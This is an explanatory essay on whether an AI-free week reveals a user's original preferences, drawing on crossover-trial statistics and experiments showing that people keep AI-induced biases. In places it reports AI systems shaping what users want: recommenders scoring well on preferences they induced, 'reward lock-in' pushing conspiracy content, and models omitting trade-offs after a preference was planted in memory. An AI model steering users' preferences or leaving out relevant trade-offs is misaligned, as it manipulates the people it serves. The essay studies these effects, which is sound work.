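# Whether Choices Made Without AI After Long Assistance Still Reveal Original Preferences

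## What a period without AI is meant to measure

Many AI systems learn what a person wants from her choices, and many of them also help her choose, so they may be learning from choices they influenced. One suggested solution is an unassisted period, when the person decides without the assistant for a while. The system then treats her choices during that time as a record of her preferences without its influence.

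Ruth, a hypothetical user, has had an AI assistant for two years. It plans her dinners, picks articles for her to read and suggests how much to save each month, and she accepts most of its suggestions. The assistant then switches off for a week. Ruth shops, cooks, reads and spends on her own judgement while the system logs everything she does, including eating lentils on three evenings and steak on one, reading a long article about housing and putting 80 euros into savings. When the assistant comes back on, the system uses that log to update its model of her, and gives those seven days more weight than the previous two years.

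### From choices to wants

Value learning means inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a common method. The modeller first writes down how a person with given tastes would act. In the standard version, the person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the utility she expects from the option and α measures how reliably she picks the option with the highest U. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she almost always picks that option. The system starts with a probability for each guess about U, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of guesses that made the observed choices likely and lower the probability of the others.

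Chatbots depend on a related method. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers cannot write a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so they instead tune their models on data about which answers people prefer.

Economists call this premise revealed preference, the idea that choosing one option over another indicates a preference for it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938. The obvious alternative is to ask people, but they do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can shift their answers. The paper adds that builders of recommender systems have largely given up on users' ratings, which predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did.

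Choices can misrepresent a person's preferences even when nobody is helping. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict each cigarette without identifying what the smoker values. In another of their examples, a diner goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. If temptation is ignored, these visits imply that the diner prefers donuts. Under their own model, which allows for people who plan to walk past the donut shop and then give in, the same visits give a 0.59 probability that the diner prefers the café. Franklin and colleagues cite a more general formal result from 2018, in which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that, without some assumption about values, no amount of observation can determine both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it.

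### What assistance does to the evidence

An assistant adds a further cause to every choice. The choice model that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use makes the difficulty easy to see. In it, the chance that a user picks an item depends on her taste for the item and also on how much of the list it fills. For lentils and steak, the odds are

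(lentils' share of the list ÷ steak's share) × e^(β × (taste for lentils − taste for steak)),

where β does the job that α did above. Suppose Ruth ate lentils nine times for every steak. If the assistant offered the two equally often, her tastes have to account for the whole factor of nine, and she likes lentils a good deal more. If it offered lentils nine times as often, the exponential equals one and she has no preference between them. The record of her dinners is identical.

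A system that doesn't account for this can end up learning from its own output. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives an example with two film viewers whose tastes differ. The recommender collects ratings of the films it chose to show, infers that both viewers like drama, shows them more drama, and ends up predicting the same taste for both.

A system can keep a list of the options it offered and correct for them. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) went further in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, claiming that, under stated assumptions, they could recover users' "intrinsic" preferences from a single snapshot of their ratings. It is harder to correct for what the assistant told Ruth about each option, or failed to tell her. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports tests of language models on decisions with a real trade-off. With neutral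 memory, two models never picked an option without mentioning the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference in memory, the same models picked an option without mentioning it in 80 to 95% of answers. A user who follows such an answer has not weighed what it left out, so her choice is little evidence of how she would have weighed it.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) lists research on assistants whose actions interfere with what they learn about a person. This research is part of the work on assistance games, which are mathematical models of a machine helping someone whose goals it does not know. One remedy is to make suggestions at random, so that they don't depend on past ratings. But *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* points out that random suggestions make the service worse. If people instead went without the assistant for a week,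 they would have worse service only for that week.

### The assumption behind the unassisted week

The design assumes that removing the assistant removes its influence. In terms of the formula, the list Ruth chooses from, which is now the supermarket shelf plus whatever comes to mind, must no longer favour what the assistant used to offer. Her tastes must also be what they would have been without it. Switching off the software doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, the dishes that come to mind in the shop may well be ones the assistant suggested last year.

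A toy example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person's original preferences return once an AI system stops influencing him. At each step, the system can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues use the example to show that the two Bobs disagree about what the system should do. They stipulate his quick recovery, so the example is not evidence that people recover this way.

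Suppose instead that Bob stays a conspiracy theorist through the quiet step. A system that samples his wishes then would record +100 and treat it as free of AI influence. The 2024 paper also shows that if a system takes the influenced Bob's wishes as its fixed target, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, which the paper calls "reward lock-in". A contaminated record could therefore do more harm than a merely noisy one, because the system would treat the effect of its earlier influence as Bob's permission to continue.

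Scheduling periods without AI to record people's preferences is an idea under discussion, but no published proposal appears to do it. People do schedule time without AI for other reasons. Two Singapore health groups introduced "AI-free periods" for doctors, which Ang's *AI-fasting* (2025) defends on the ground that professionals who rely on machines lose their skills. A course at Rowan University holds sessions without technology to build leadership skills, according to AACSB's *‘Technology Timeouts’ Revitalize Critical Thinking* (2026). Saig and Rosenfeld's *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) studies when a recommender should prompt users to pause in order to promote their long-term engagement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studies how readily people take an AI adviser's advice when it stays silent on two of eight financial decisions. The Integrity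 Institute's *Periodic Preference Reset* has a similar name, but it would erase a platform's profile of a user without changing the user's own preferences.

A doctor's week without AI succeeds if she is better at her job afterwards, but a week meant for measurement should change Ruth as little as possible. If she relearns how to cook on Thursday, her dinners on Monday and Saturday are no longer samples of the same thing.

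### Three things the record might show

Even a log with no errors would leave open which preferences it measures. Suppose that Ruth ate meat at five dinners a week before she had an assistant. In the two years since, she has grown older, read a book about farming and been warned by her doctor about cholesterol. If she had never had the assistant, she would now want meat three times a week, but after two years of well-chosen vegetable recipes, she wants it once a week.

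Before the assistance, Ruth preferred five dinners. Her original preference, in the sense that matters most here, is three, the number she would choose now had the assistance never been given. She now prefers one, and because the assistant caused the difference from three, this is an assistance-shaped preference. Life accounts for two dinners of the total change, and the assistant for the other two. Anyone who compares the unassisted week with Ruth's habits of two years ago will attribute all four to the assistant, and an engineer who restores her old profile will undo the effect of the doctor's warning as well as that of the recipes.

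Ruth's preferences would have changed even without AI. Had she never used an assistant, she would want meat three times a week now, compared with five times a week two years ago. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects research on such ordinary change. For instance, older adults put more weight on close relationships and emotional stability. Some changes are much faster, since hunger alone alters how impatient people are and how they judge risk. A single week without AI therefore gives only a rough measure even of what Ruth wants now.

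The verdict on a system can reverse depending on which preferences it is judged against. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues simulated users and scored the same recommendations against the preferences users started with, those they would have developed under random recommendations, and those the recommender had induced. A recommender trained for long-run engagement scored −0.08 on the initial preferences, −1.09 on those formed under random recommendations, and 7.49 on the induced ones. The researchers programmed how the users' preferences shift, so the figures are not evidence about real people, but they show that a system can look much better when it is judged by preferences it helped create.

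The original preference is the natural target for a designer who wants to remove only the AI's influence, but it is the least definite of the three. Without the assistant, Ruth might have bought a cookbook or rung her sister, and either could have influenced her choices. Kanwal and Tran measure an AI system's influence against a baseline course of development but leave open what that baseline should be. It might be minimal intervention in some settings and perhaps a human tutor in education. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was a person with access to all content and the ability to process it. No such person exists, so they used random recommendations instead. All of this assumes that there is a stored preference to find, which those who think people construct preferences as they choose would dispute.

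Some would reject the preferences Ruth would have had without the assistant as a target. Her present wishes are hers, whatever their history, and a system that overrides them in favor of hypothetical ones looks paternalistic. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes a similar case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. Siding with the earlier Alice has a drawback too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system that learns only from historical preferences gives all the weight to a user's past selves and none to her future ones. Whose wishes should count is a moral question that can't be settled with a week of shopping receipts. The receipts bear on a narrower question, which is how far Ruth's choices without the assistant differ from those she would have made had she never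 used it.

### How assistance can outlast the assistant

Carryover is any effect of an earlier treatment on behaviour after the treatment has stopped. Statisticians have formal methods for handling it in trials that give each patient two treatments in turn. A washout is a pause between treatment and measurement that allows carryover to fade. If the system logged only the last four of Ruth's seven days without AI, the first three would be a washout.

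Carryover could affect Ruth's week in four ways, including anchoring and habit. Anchoring occurs when a number or suggestion seen earlier influences a later judgement. The assistant proposed saving 80 euros a month for two years, and when Ruth decides for herself, she starts from 80 and adjusts a little. A habit is a learned response that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. When Ruth shops on Monday, she puts lentils in the basket before she has thought about dinner.

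Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice while something else does the work. Ruth can no longer plan a meal around what is in the fridge, so she eats toast, which is logged as a preference. The final route is lasting preference change, in which Ruth has come to like lentils and would choose them after carefully considering every alternative.

Anchoring, habit and deskilling can all make the log misrepresent what Ruth wants today. After a lasting change in preference, the log can accurately show what she wants today and still misrepresent her original preference. One of these effects can also lead to another. People tend to prefer activities that come easily to them, as Franklin and colleagues note, so a cook who has lost her skill may in time stop wanting to cook.

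A longer washout helps only with effects that fade on their own. The influence of an old number might weaken in a few days, and a habit might weaken over a longer period. But a lost skill needs practice to recover, and a permanent change in preference will remain however long the system waits before it starts the log.

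## What can be inferred from choices made after assistance ends

How much a week without the assistant can show depends on what else goes into the choices Ruth makes that week. It helps to write each measured choice as a sum:

measured choice = baseline + period effect + carryover + noise

The baseline is what she chose before she had the assistant. The period effect is the change since then from other causes, such as her age, food prices or her doctor's warning. Carryover is whatever the earlier assistance still adds or takes away, and noise is chance variation from day to day. Her original preference is the baseline plus the period effect.

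For Ruth's meat dinners the sum is 5 − 2 − 2, or one dinner in an average unassisted week. The log records only that total. A baseline of five, a period effect of minus four and no carryover would also produce one dinner, and in that case the log would match her original preference exactly. Any amount can move from carryover to the other terms without changing the total, so no amount of data from Ruth's unassisted weeks can distinguish these accounts. Logging more days only averages out the noise. A record from before the assistance would establish the baseline, but not the split between the period effect and carryover.

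*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2024) defines carryover by comparing two histories. Applied to an assistant, Y(1,0) is what a person chooses in an unassisted period that follows assistance, and Y(0,0) is what she would choose in the same period with no assistance before it. Carryover is the average difference Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), and Y(0,0) is the original preference. Someone who has used the assistant has lived only the first history, so Y(0,0) has to be estimated from other people or from an assumption about how fast the assistant's influence fades.

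### Giving two groups opposite orders

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they give one patient two treatments in turn. They commonly use a two-period crossover (AB/BA), randomly assigning patients to receive treatment A and then B, or B and then A. This design suits chronic conditions such as asthma or high blood pressure, where a treatment's effect disappears once the patient stops taking it. Researchers have also used it with biased AI advice.

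Testing treatments in both orders helps separate their effects from the period effect, meaning changes that happen over time regardless of treatment. A textbook chapter, *Crossover trials*, gives the example of headache drugs. If every patient takes drug A first and drug B second, and the weather changes in between, nobody can tell whether the drug or the weather made the difference. The unassisted week has the same weakness because every user has the assistant first and goes without it second.

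In an invented example, A is a period with an assistant that favours vegetarian meals, and B is a period without one. Without any assistance, 60% of people's dinners would be vegetarian in the first period and 64% in the second. The assistant adds 20 percentage points while it is on, and 10 of those points persist into the next period.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 80% (assisted) | 74% (unassisted) |
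| BA | 60% (unassisted) | 84% (assisted) |

To estimate the assistant's effect, the researcher subtracts the unassisted figure from the assisted one in each group and averages the results. The differences are 6 and 24 points and their average is 15, although the true effect is 20. The four-point rise between periods drops out, because it lowers one difference and raises the other. Carryover does not drop out. Shi and Ye show that the expected estimate is

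½ × (θ₁ + θ₂ − λ₀ − λ₁),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the treatment's effects in the two periods, λ₀ is the carryover into a period without treatment, and λ₁ is the difference that earlier treatment makes to someone who is on treatment in the second period. In the example both effects are 20, λ₀ is 10 and λ₁ is zero, so the estimate falls five points short.

Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page from a statistics course, explains that if two treatments have the same lasting effect, those effects cancel out. Two similar drugs might meet that condition, but having an assistant and not having one almost certainly do not, because a period without advice has a much smaller lasting effect than a period with it.

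For a drug trial, a shortfall of this kind is often acceptable. In *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, Willan and Pater (1986) calculated how much carryover would make it better to give each patient only one treatment, and concluded that in many situations this amount is "substantial and unlikely to exist". In *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, Willan gives the threshold as a fraction of the treatment effect, 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two readings. At a correlation of 0.5 the threshold is one, so the crossover would still be the more powerful test even if carryover were nearly as large as the treatment effect. Shi and Ye's more general analysis gives the same threshold. They add that carryover that shrinks the estimate makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect, but doesn't raise the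 rate of false positives.

This defence does not help someone who wants to know what people prefer. In the example, the carryover is well below the threshold, and the crossover would be a good way to test whether the assistant changes what people eat. But the 74% reading from the unassisted period is ten points above the original share of 64%, because it includes all of the carryover, while the estimate of the assistant's effect includes only half. A never-assisted group would show the original share, but an AB/BA trial has no such group, so the 64% does not appear in the table.

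### Testing for carryover

In 1965 the statistician Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure to check for carryover. The researcher first adds up each person's two readings. Everyone has received both treatments and lived through both periods, so the average totals of the two groups should match if there is no carryover. In the example they are 154 and 144. If the totals differ significantly, the researcher compares the groups on the first period alone, which no earlier treatment could have affected. Otherwise, the researcher uses both periods.

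Statisticians recommended this two-stage procedure for more than two decades. Then in 1989 Peter Freeman examined the two stages as a single procedure and showed that it produces far too many false positives. Senn's *Testing Times* illustrates the problem with a simulation of 1,000 trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments did not differ and there was no carryover. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 50 of them. The standard crossover analysis gave one in exactly 50, and the two-stage procedure gave one in 91. The test for carryover was significant by chance in 99 of the trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then gave a false positive.

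Errors in the two stages are linked because the stages share data. Suppose the random draw puts more of the people who like vegetables in one group. That group's totals will be higher, which looks like carryover. The researcher then uses only the first period, where the same group is also higher, which looks like a treatment effect. The discarded analysis would have avoided this error because it compares each person with herself.

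Freeman's objection concerns what researchers do after the test finds carryover. For an unassisted week, the more tempting mistake is to conclude from a non-significant result that no carryover occurred, which Senn calls an abuse of testing. The test is weak because it compares different people, who vary a great deal to begin with. Suppose one group in a trial of the size Senn simulated, with the same correlation of 0.7 between a patient's two readings, has carryover worth half a standard deviation of patients' scores. By a rough calculation, the carryover test would detect it about 17% of the time, while the crossover analysis would detect a treatment effect of the same size about 85% of the time.

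Switching people back and forth more often does not fix the two-stage analysis. Kabaila and Vicendese (2011), in *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials*, studied a version with four periods, which resembles a schedule of repeated weeks without assistance. This design has a better test for carryover because differences between people do not affect it, but the two-stage analysis still failed, however large the sample. According to *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design*, a third period that repeats one of the treatments would allow researchers to estimate the carryover. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how long carryover lasts. Kabaila and Vicendese assume that it reaches only the next period, which would be a strong assumption to make about two years of advice.

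Senn (2022) complains in *Viewpoint* that the two-stage procedure still appears more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. He advises designing trials to rule out carryover, using what biology and pharmacology can establish about how long a treatment acts. "Statistical manipulation is not the cure for carry-over," he writes in *Testing Times*. To do the same for Ruth, we would need to know how quickly the effect of advice wears off, and nobody knows that as well as pharmacologists know how quickly the body clears a drug.

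### Withdrawing a treatment from one person

Psychologists who study single individuals have a design, called ABA, that looks closer to the unassisted week. The researcher measures a behaviour without treatment (phase A), introduces the treatment (phase B), and then withdraws it (a second phase A). Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* explains that the treatment begins only when the behaviour in the first phase is stable. Aubrey Daniels International's *Stability and Change* uses "stable" to mean that the behaviour varies unsystematically around some average. If the behaviour changes in phase B and returns to its old level in the final phase, the treatment probably caused the change.

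This reasoning depends on the behaviour being able to return to its earlier level. According to Aubrey Daniels International's *Behavioral Hiccups and Other Manifestations of Change*, Murray Sidman's *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960), the classic text on the method, used learning a new behaviour as an example of a transition between steady states. The behaviour is absent at first, then appears in rough forms, and finally becomes fluent. Ending the lessons does not reverse that sequence. Behaviour analysts call such behaviour irreversible, which Meller's *ABA Glossary* defines as unable to return to its baseline level when the treatment stops. If Ruth's assistant taught her to make a good lentil curry, she will still know how to make it after the assistant is switched off.

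If a behaviour doesn't revert when treatment stops, an ABA design (baseline, treatment, baseline) can miss a treatment that worked, because the final phase looks like the treatment phase. In such cases, researchers often start the treatment at a different time for each person and check whether each person's behaviour changes after their own start date. This method can show that an assistant changed what people chose, but not what they would choose now if they had never used it.

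The record of an unassisted week also usually lacks the first A phase, because the system begins collecting data when Ruth begins using it. The B phase and the final A phase therefore have no baseline. Even a complete ABA record could mislead. Suppose Ruth's assistant had promoted meat, so carryover added two meat dinners a week instead of removing two. Her doctor's warning and the other changes in her life would still take away two. Her unassisted week would then have five meat dinners, as many as before she had the assistant. An analyst would probably conclude that the assistant's influence had gone, even though her original preference would still be three.

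### Why washout suits drugs better than learning

Drug researchers can base the length of a washout, the break between treatments, on the drug's measured half-life, which is the time it takes for its concentration in the blood to fall by half. A Penn State course page gives the example of a washout lasting five half-lives, after which about 3% of the drug remains. A treatment may still have lasting effects after that, and the page mentions permanent liver damage and what people learn from taking an educational test.

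It is not obvious how long an earlier treatment keeps affecting economic behaviour. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, says that the right washout depends on the context and suggests finding it through pilot studies that vary the gap. His examples range from minutes to most of a year. In a lab study by Gneezy, 50 people judged two stories about a car salesman's lie, which cost the buyer $250 in repairs in one story and $1,000 in the other. Another 50 people judged only one story. Among those who saw only one, 36% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a single comparison can alter a judgement made minutes later. In List's own study of sports card dealers, a gap of a few hours seems to have been enough. The dealers bargained with hundreds of customers a day and had no reason to remember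 any one of them. Ruth, who spent two years with one adviser, is at the other extreme.

A longer gap shrinks the carryover but lets the period effect grow. List describes a study by Rodemeier that sold carbon offsets to real customers and surveyed them 10 to 11 months later. The customers' purchases implied that they would pay about 16 euros per tonne of CO₂, and their survey answers implied about 200. The gap left time for climate news to change people's views and for some customers to drop out, and the survey questions were hypothetical, so the difference has several possible causes.

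The effects of some experiences cannot wash out. *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives the example of a surprise memory test, which a researcher can't repeat on the same people because they would no longer be surprised. Greenwald (1976) writes more generally in *Within-Subjects Designs* that spacing treatments apart reduces carryover only to the extent that their effects are temporary. He considers balancing the order of treatments only a partial fix, because the interference may be stronger in one order than in the other. For a study of whether violent television makes children aggressive, he thinks researchers might do better to show each child only one type of programme, since the first programme could still be influencing a child when they test the effect of the second.

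Greenwald lists two more ways that measuring the same person repeatedly can distort the result. One is practice, as when Ruth's cooking improves during the week. The other is sensitisation, which happens when people notice what has changed and respond to what they think the change is for. His example is a researcher who keeps changing the lighting in a room to see how it affects people's work, and one of his remedies is to change the lighting too gradually for them to notice. But Ruth would notice her assistant disappearing for a week. She might order steak to prove that she doesn't need the assistant, or eat lentils because she suspects it will check what she ate.

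He also defends designs that measure the same people repeatedly, arguing that they can resemble ordinary life better than a clean experiment does. So if Ruth will keep alternating between weeks with the assistant and weeks without it, her choices in one week off are reasonable evidence of how she will choose in the next, including the carryover from the assisted weeks, but much weaker evidence of her original preference.

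Shi and Ye call this problem the behavioral carry-over effect, in which a treatment affects later outcomes because it changed how the participant behaves. They say that washout periods can hardly eliminate it. Their example is an HIV-prevention trial with 247 adolescent girls and young women. One group used a vaginal ring, replaced monthly, for six months and then took a daily pill for six months. The other group did the reverse. The researchers did not include a washout because it would have been unethical to leave the participants without protection. Shi and Ye suspected that women who had got used to the ring would find daily pills a burden.

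The data show little sign of carryover. Among the women who started with the ring, 55.6% used it consistently and 44.4% later took the pill consistently. In the other group, 48.0% took the pill consistently and 52.8% later used the ring consistently. Pill use was 3.6 points lower among women who came to it second, as the theory predicts, but ring use was also 2.8 points lower when it came second, so a general decline over the year could explain most of the gap. Shi and Ye conclude that any carryover is unlikely to have altered the trial's result much. Grizzle's comparison gives nearly equal totals, 100.0 and 100.8, as expected if there was no carryover. But with so few participants, a rough 95% margin of error on the difference between those totals is at least 17 points in either direction, so the trial is compatible with anything from no carryover to a good deal of it.

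### A reading that levels off at the wrong place

Someone might hope to avoid these difficulties by leaving the assistant off until people's choices stop changing. An invented example shows why this can fail. Suppose that 60% of people would choose a certain option had they never had an assistant. After k weeks without it, carryover adds

5 + 10 × 0.5^(k/2)

percentage points. Ten of the initial fifteen points fade, with a half-life of two weeks, and the other five are permanent. The readings are then 75% when the assistance ends, 70% after two weeks, 67.5% after four and 65.6% after eight. A researcher who waits for five half-lives, as in a drug trial, would stop at ten weeks with a reading of 65.3%. By then the weekly change is so small that ordinary noise would hide it, and the readings would pass any reasonable check for stability. They are approaching 65%, and the original share is 60%.

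No one could detect the missing five percentage points from the readings, because an original share of 65%, with ten points of carryover that fade completely, would produce the same numbers every week.

| Weeks without assistance | Reading | Carryover if the original share is 60% | Carryover if the original share is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 15.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 70.0% | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
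| 4 | 67.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 8 | 65.6% | 5.6 points | 0.6 points |

A stable reading therefore shows that whatever was fading has mostly faded, but it does not prove a return to baseline. A reading that keeps moving is more informative, because it shows that carryover or a change in the person's circumstances is still affecting their choices. If the researcher has good reason to think circumstances stayed the same, the fall from 75% to 65.6% is evidence that the assistant had been adding at least nine points.

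### One week off in thirteen

In the example above, the assistance ends permanently. With regular breaks, the influence builds up again each time the assistance resumes. In a second invented example, the user has one week off in every thirteen, or four a year. Each assisted week moves the influence a tenth of the way from its current level to a ceiling, and each unassisted week removes a tenth of the current influence. All of this influence would eventually fade if the assistance ended permanently.

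After enough cycles, the influence just before each break settles at

(1 − 0.9¹²) ÷ (1 − 0.9¹³) ≈ 0.96,

or about 96% of its ceiling. The week off brings it down to about 87%, and the next twelve weeks bring it back up. If the ceiling is worth 15 points on a choice with an original share of 60%, the unassisted week will give readings between about 73% and 74.5%.

After a person starts using the assistant, her choices during the first break reflect her original preferences better than those during later breaks, because the assistant's influence is then only 72% of its maximum. It reaches 90% by the second break and 95% by the third. The logs would therefore show her unassisted choices shifting during the first year and then staying almost the same from one break to the next. They stabilize because the assistant's influence is close to its maximum, though this could be mistaken for her tastes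 having settled.

Spreading the breaks out differently would change little. When influence builds and fades at the same rate, its average level over the whole cycle equals the share of weeks with assistance, which is twelve thirteenths here. Someone who alternated one week on with one week off would still hover around half the ceiling. Faster fading would lower these levels, and the rates are made up, so they don't show how quickly the influence of real advice wears off. At these rates, Ruth would need about 22 weeks without the assistant for its influence to fall below a tenth of the ceiling. In those five months she would have time to relearn how to cook, and the food in the shops would change with the seasons.

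## Experiments that take AI advice away

The last examples used invented rates for how fast influence built up and faded. Psychologists have measured something similar on a small scale. They let people do a task with an AI's advice, switch the advice off, and count how often people still answer as the AI would have.

### Advice that is always wrong in one place

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants played clinicians checking tissue samples for a made-up disease. Each sample was an image of 2,500 randomly scattered dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that mostly dark samples were positive and mostly light ones were negative, and the other half learned the reverse. The researchers kept only people who got at least five of six practice samples right.

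Some participants then saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. The researchers had fixed the labels in advance. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. These 40/60 samples were slightly harder than most, but people working alone still classified about 94% of them correctly. Participants could catch the bad advice by applying a rule they had just learned to the image.

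In the first experiment, assisted psychology students misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for students who had no labels.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a later phase of 25 samples in which nobody had labels. While the labels were on, the assisted group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for the never-assisted group. After the labels were removed, the error rates were 18% and 5%. So the AI's advice added 29 percentage points of error, and 13 points remained after the advice stopped. Errors on the other samples that had a right answer stayed close to zero, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

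Five of the later samples were exactly half dark and half light. Neither group had seen such a sample before, and the rule did not assign them to a category. Participants who had previously had AI help put 58% of these samples in the category that the AI had wrongly favoured for the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for participants who had never had help.

People varied widely around these averages. In the formerly assisted group, individual error rates on 40/60 samples had a standard deviation of 31 points. It would have been about 17 points if everyone had had the same 18% chance of misclassifying a sample. Some people had evidently taken on much more of the AI's error than others, so subtracting the average carryover from everyone's record would correct some people too little and others too much.

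### A crossover with very large carryover

In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in random order. The instructions made clear when the AI was on or off. Error rates on the 40/60 samples show that people who began without the AI were no better protected against its bad advice, contrary to what Vicente and Matute expected.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
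|---|---|---|
| Assisted first | 37% (assisted) | 33% (unassisted) |
| Unassisted first | 7% (unassisted) | 37% (assisted) |

This is the AB/BA crossover described earlier, but with real figures. Vicente and Matute do not report the standard crossover estimate, but it can be calculated from their results. The assisted figure exceeds the unassisted one by 4 points in one group and by 30 in the other, so the average effect of the AI appears to be 17 points. The first phase alone gives 37 − 7 = 30 points, so carryover has reduced the crossover estimate by almost half.

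In the same figures, people who had just stopped receiving AI advice erred on 33% of the samples, 26 points more than the 7% among people who had not yet received it. These rates come from different phases, but the never-assisted group in the second experiment barely changed between phases, so the passage of time probably contributed little to the difference. On these numbers, nearly nine tenths of the AI's effect remained after it was removed.

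Even Grizzle's test detects carryover of this size. The two groups' totals are 70 and 44, and in an equivalent comparison by Vicente and Matute, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The top row of the table is worrying for Ruth's case because she also had the assistant first. In that row, errors fell from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off, and an analyst who saw only those figures might well conclude that the AI had made little difference. If Ruth's dinners hardly change during her week without the assistant, that could mean either that it never influenced her or that almost all of its influence remains.

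### Slow to look again, or taught a new rule

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who have been relying on labels may need time to go back to examining each sample carefully, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels.

The researchers find reasons to favour the explanation that people were following a new rule. If people were only slow to regain control, their errors should have fallen as the unassisted phase went on, but in the third experiment errors did not fall significantly between the first half of that phase and the second. People also made the error on the half-and-half samples, on which the AI had never given advice.

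A shifted cut-off would fit these results. Someone who learned that mostly dark samples are positive should set the cut-off at 50% dark cells. If the AI's answers led her to set it a little below 40%, she would call samples with 40% or 50% dark cells positive, but would still call nearly all samples with 30% dark cells negative. In the third experiment, participants who had previously received AI help got only 5% of the 30% samples wrong.

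Whether an unassisted week would work depends on which explanation is right. If people only needed time to start paying attention, a short washout would be enough. If they had learned a rule, they would keep applying it until something corrected them, and nothing in these experiments did, because participants in the later phase saw only the samples. Daily life corrects some mistakes, since a bad recipe tastes bad whoever suggested it. But Ruth won't learn at the supermarket that she would want meat more often if she had never had an assistant.

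Carryover also differed widely between the two experiments, with later error rates of 18% in the second and 33% in the third. Wrong labels made up a sixth of the advice in the second experiment and a quarter in the third, and the higher share may have made the AI's rule easier to pick up. It should also have made the mistakes easier to notice. In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group said they had detected errors in the advice, compared with 81% of all participants in the third. Knowing that the AI made mistakes evidently did not stop people from repeating them.

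### Warning people beforehand

If people absorb bad advice because they trust it, a warning might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with the same task. In the first, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rates on the samples for which the AI's advice was always wrong. The second experiment's rates are averages of two equal subgroups.

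| Experiment and group | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% of advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% of advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: given no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never assisted | 4% | 6% |

In every experiment, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones after the AI was removed, but the evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in the unassisted phase. In the second, the difference was significant over the whole task. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and the difference after it was removed (15% errors for warned participants, 24% for unwarned) was not significant.

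The results of Vicente and Matute's third experiment are at least as consistent with the warning halving carryover as with the warning removing it. After the AI was off, the warned group's error rate was 15%, nine points above the never-assisted group's and nine points below the unwarned group's. Vicente and Matute emphasise that the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the never-assisted group and the warned group did not, which they take as evidence that the warning reduced carryover. Tested alone, the difference between the warned and never-assisted groups would have been significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.04, but the correction for multiple comparisons raised the p-value to 0.49.

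The warnings also did little to stop the error from spreading to half-and-half samples. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly in how they classified these samples. In the third, the assisted groups leaned towards the AI's category more than people who had never had its advice.

It is hard to say what the equivalent warning would be for Ruth. The participants could use theirs because each sample had a right answer that they could check for themselves. Suggesting lentils is not a mistake, so telling Ruth that the assistant might be biased gives her nothing to check the suggestion against. Warnings can also put people off good advice. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

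### Answers given before the advice arrives

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people's judgements are their own before they see the AI's answer by asking participants to answer first. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The AI was a neural network trained on the answers of earlier participants, who had called 53% of the sets sad. The network exaggerated this slight bias and called about 65% of them sad.

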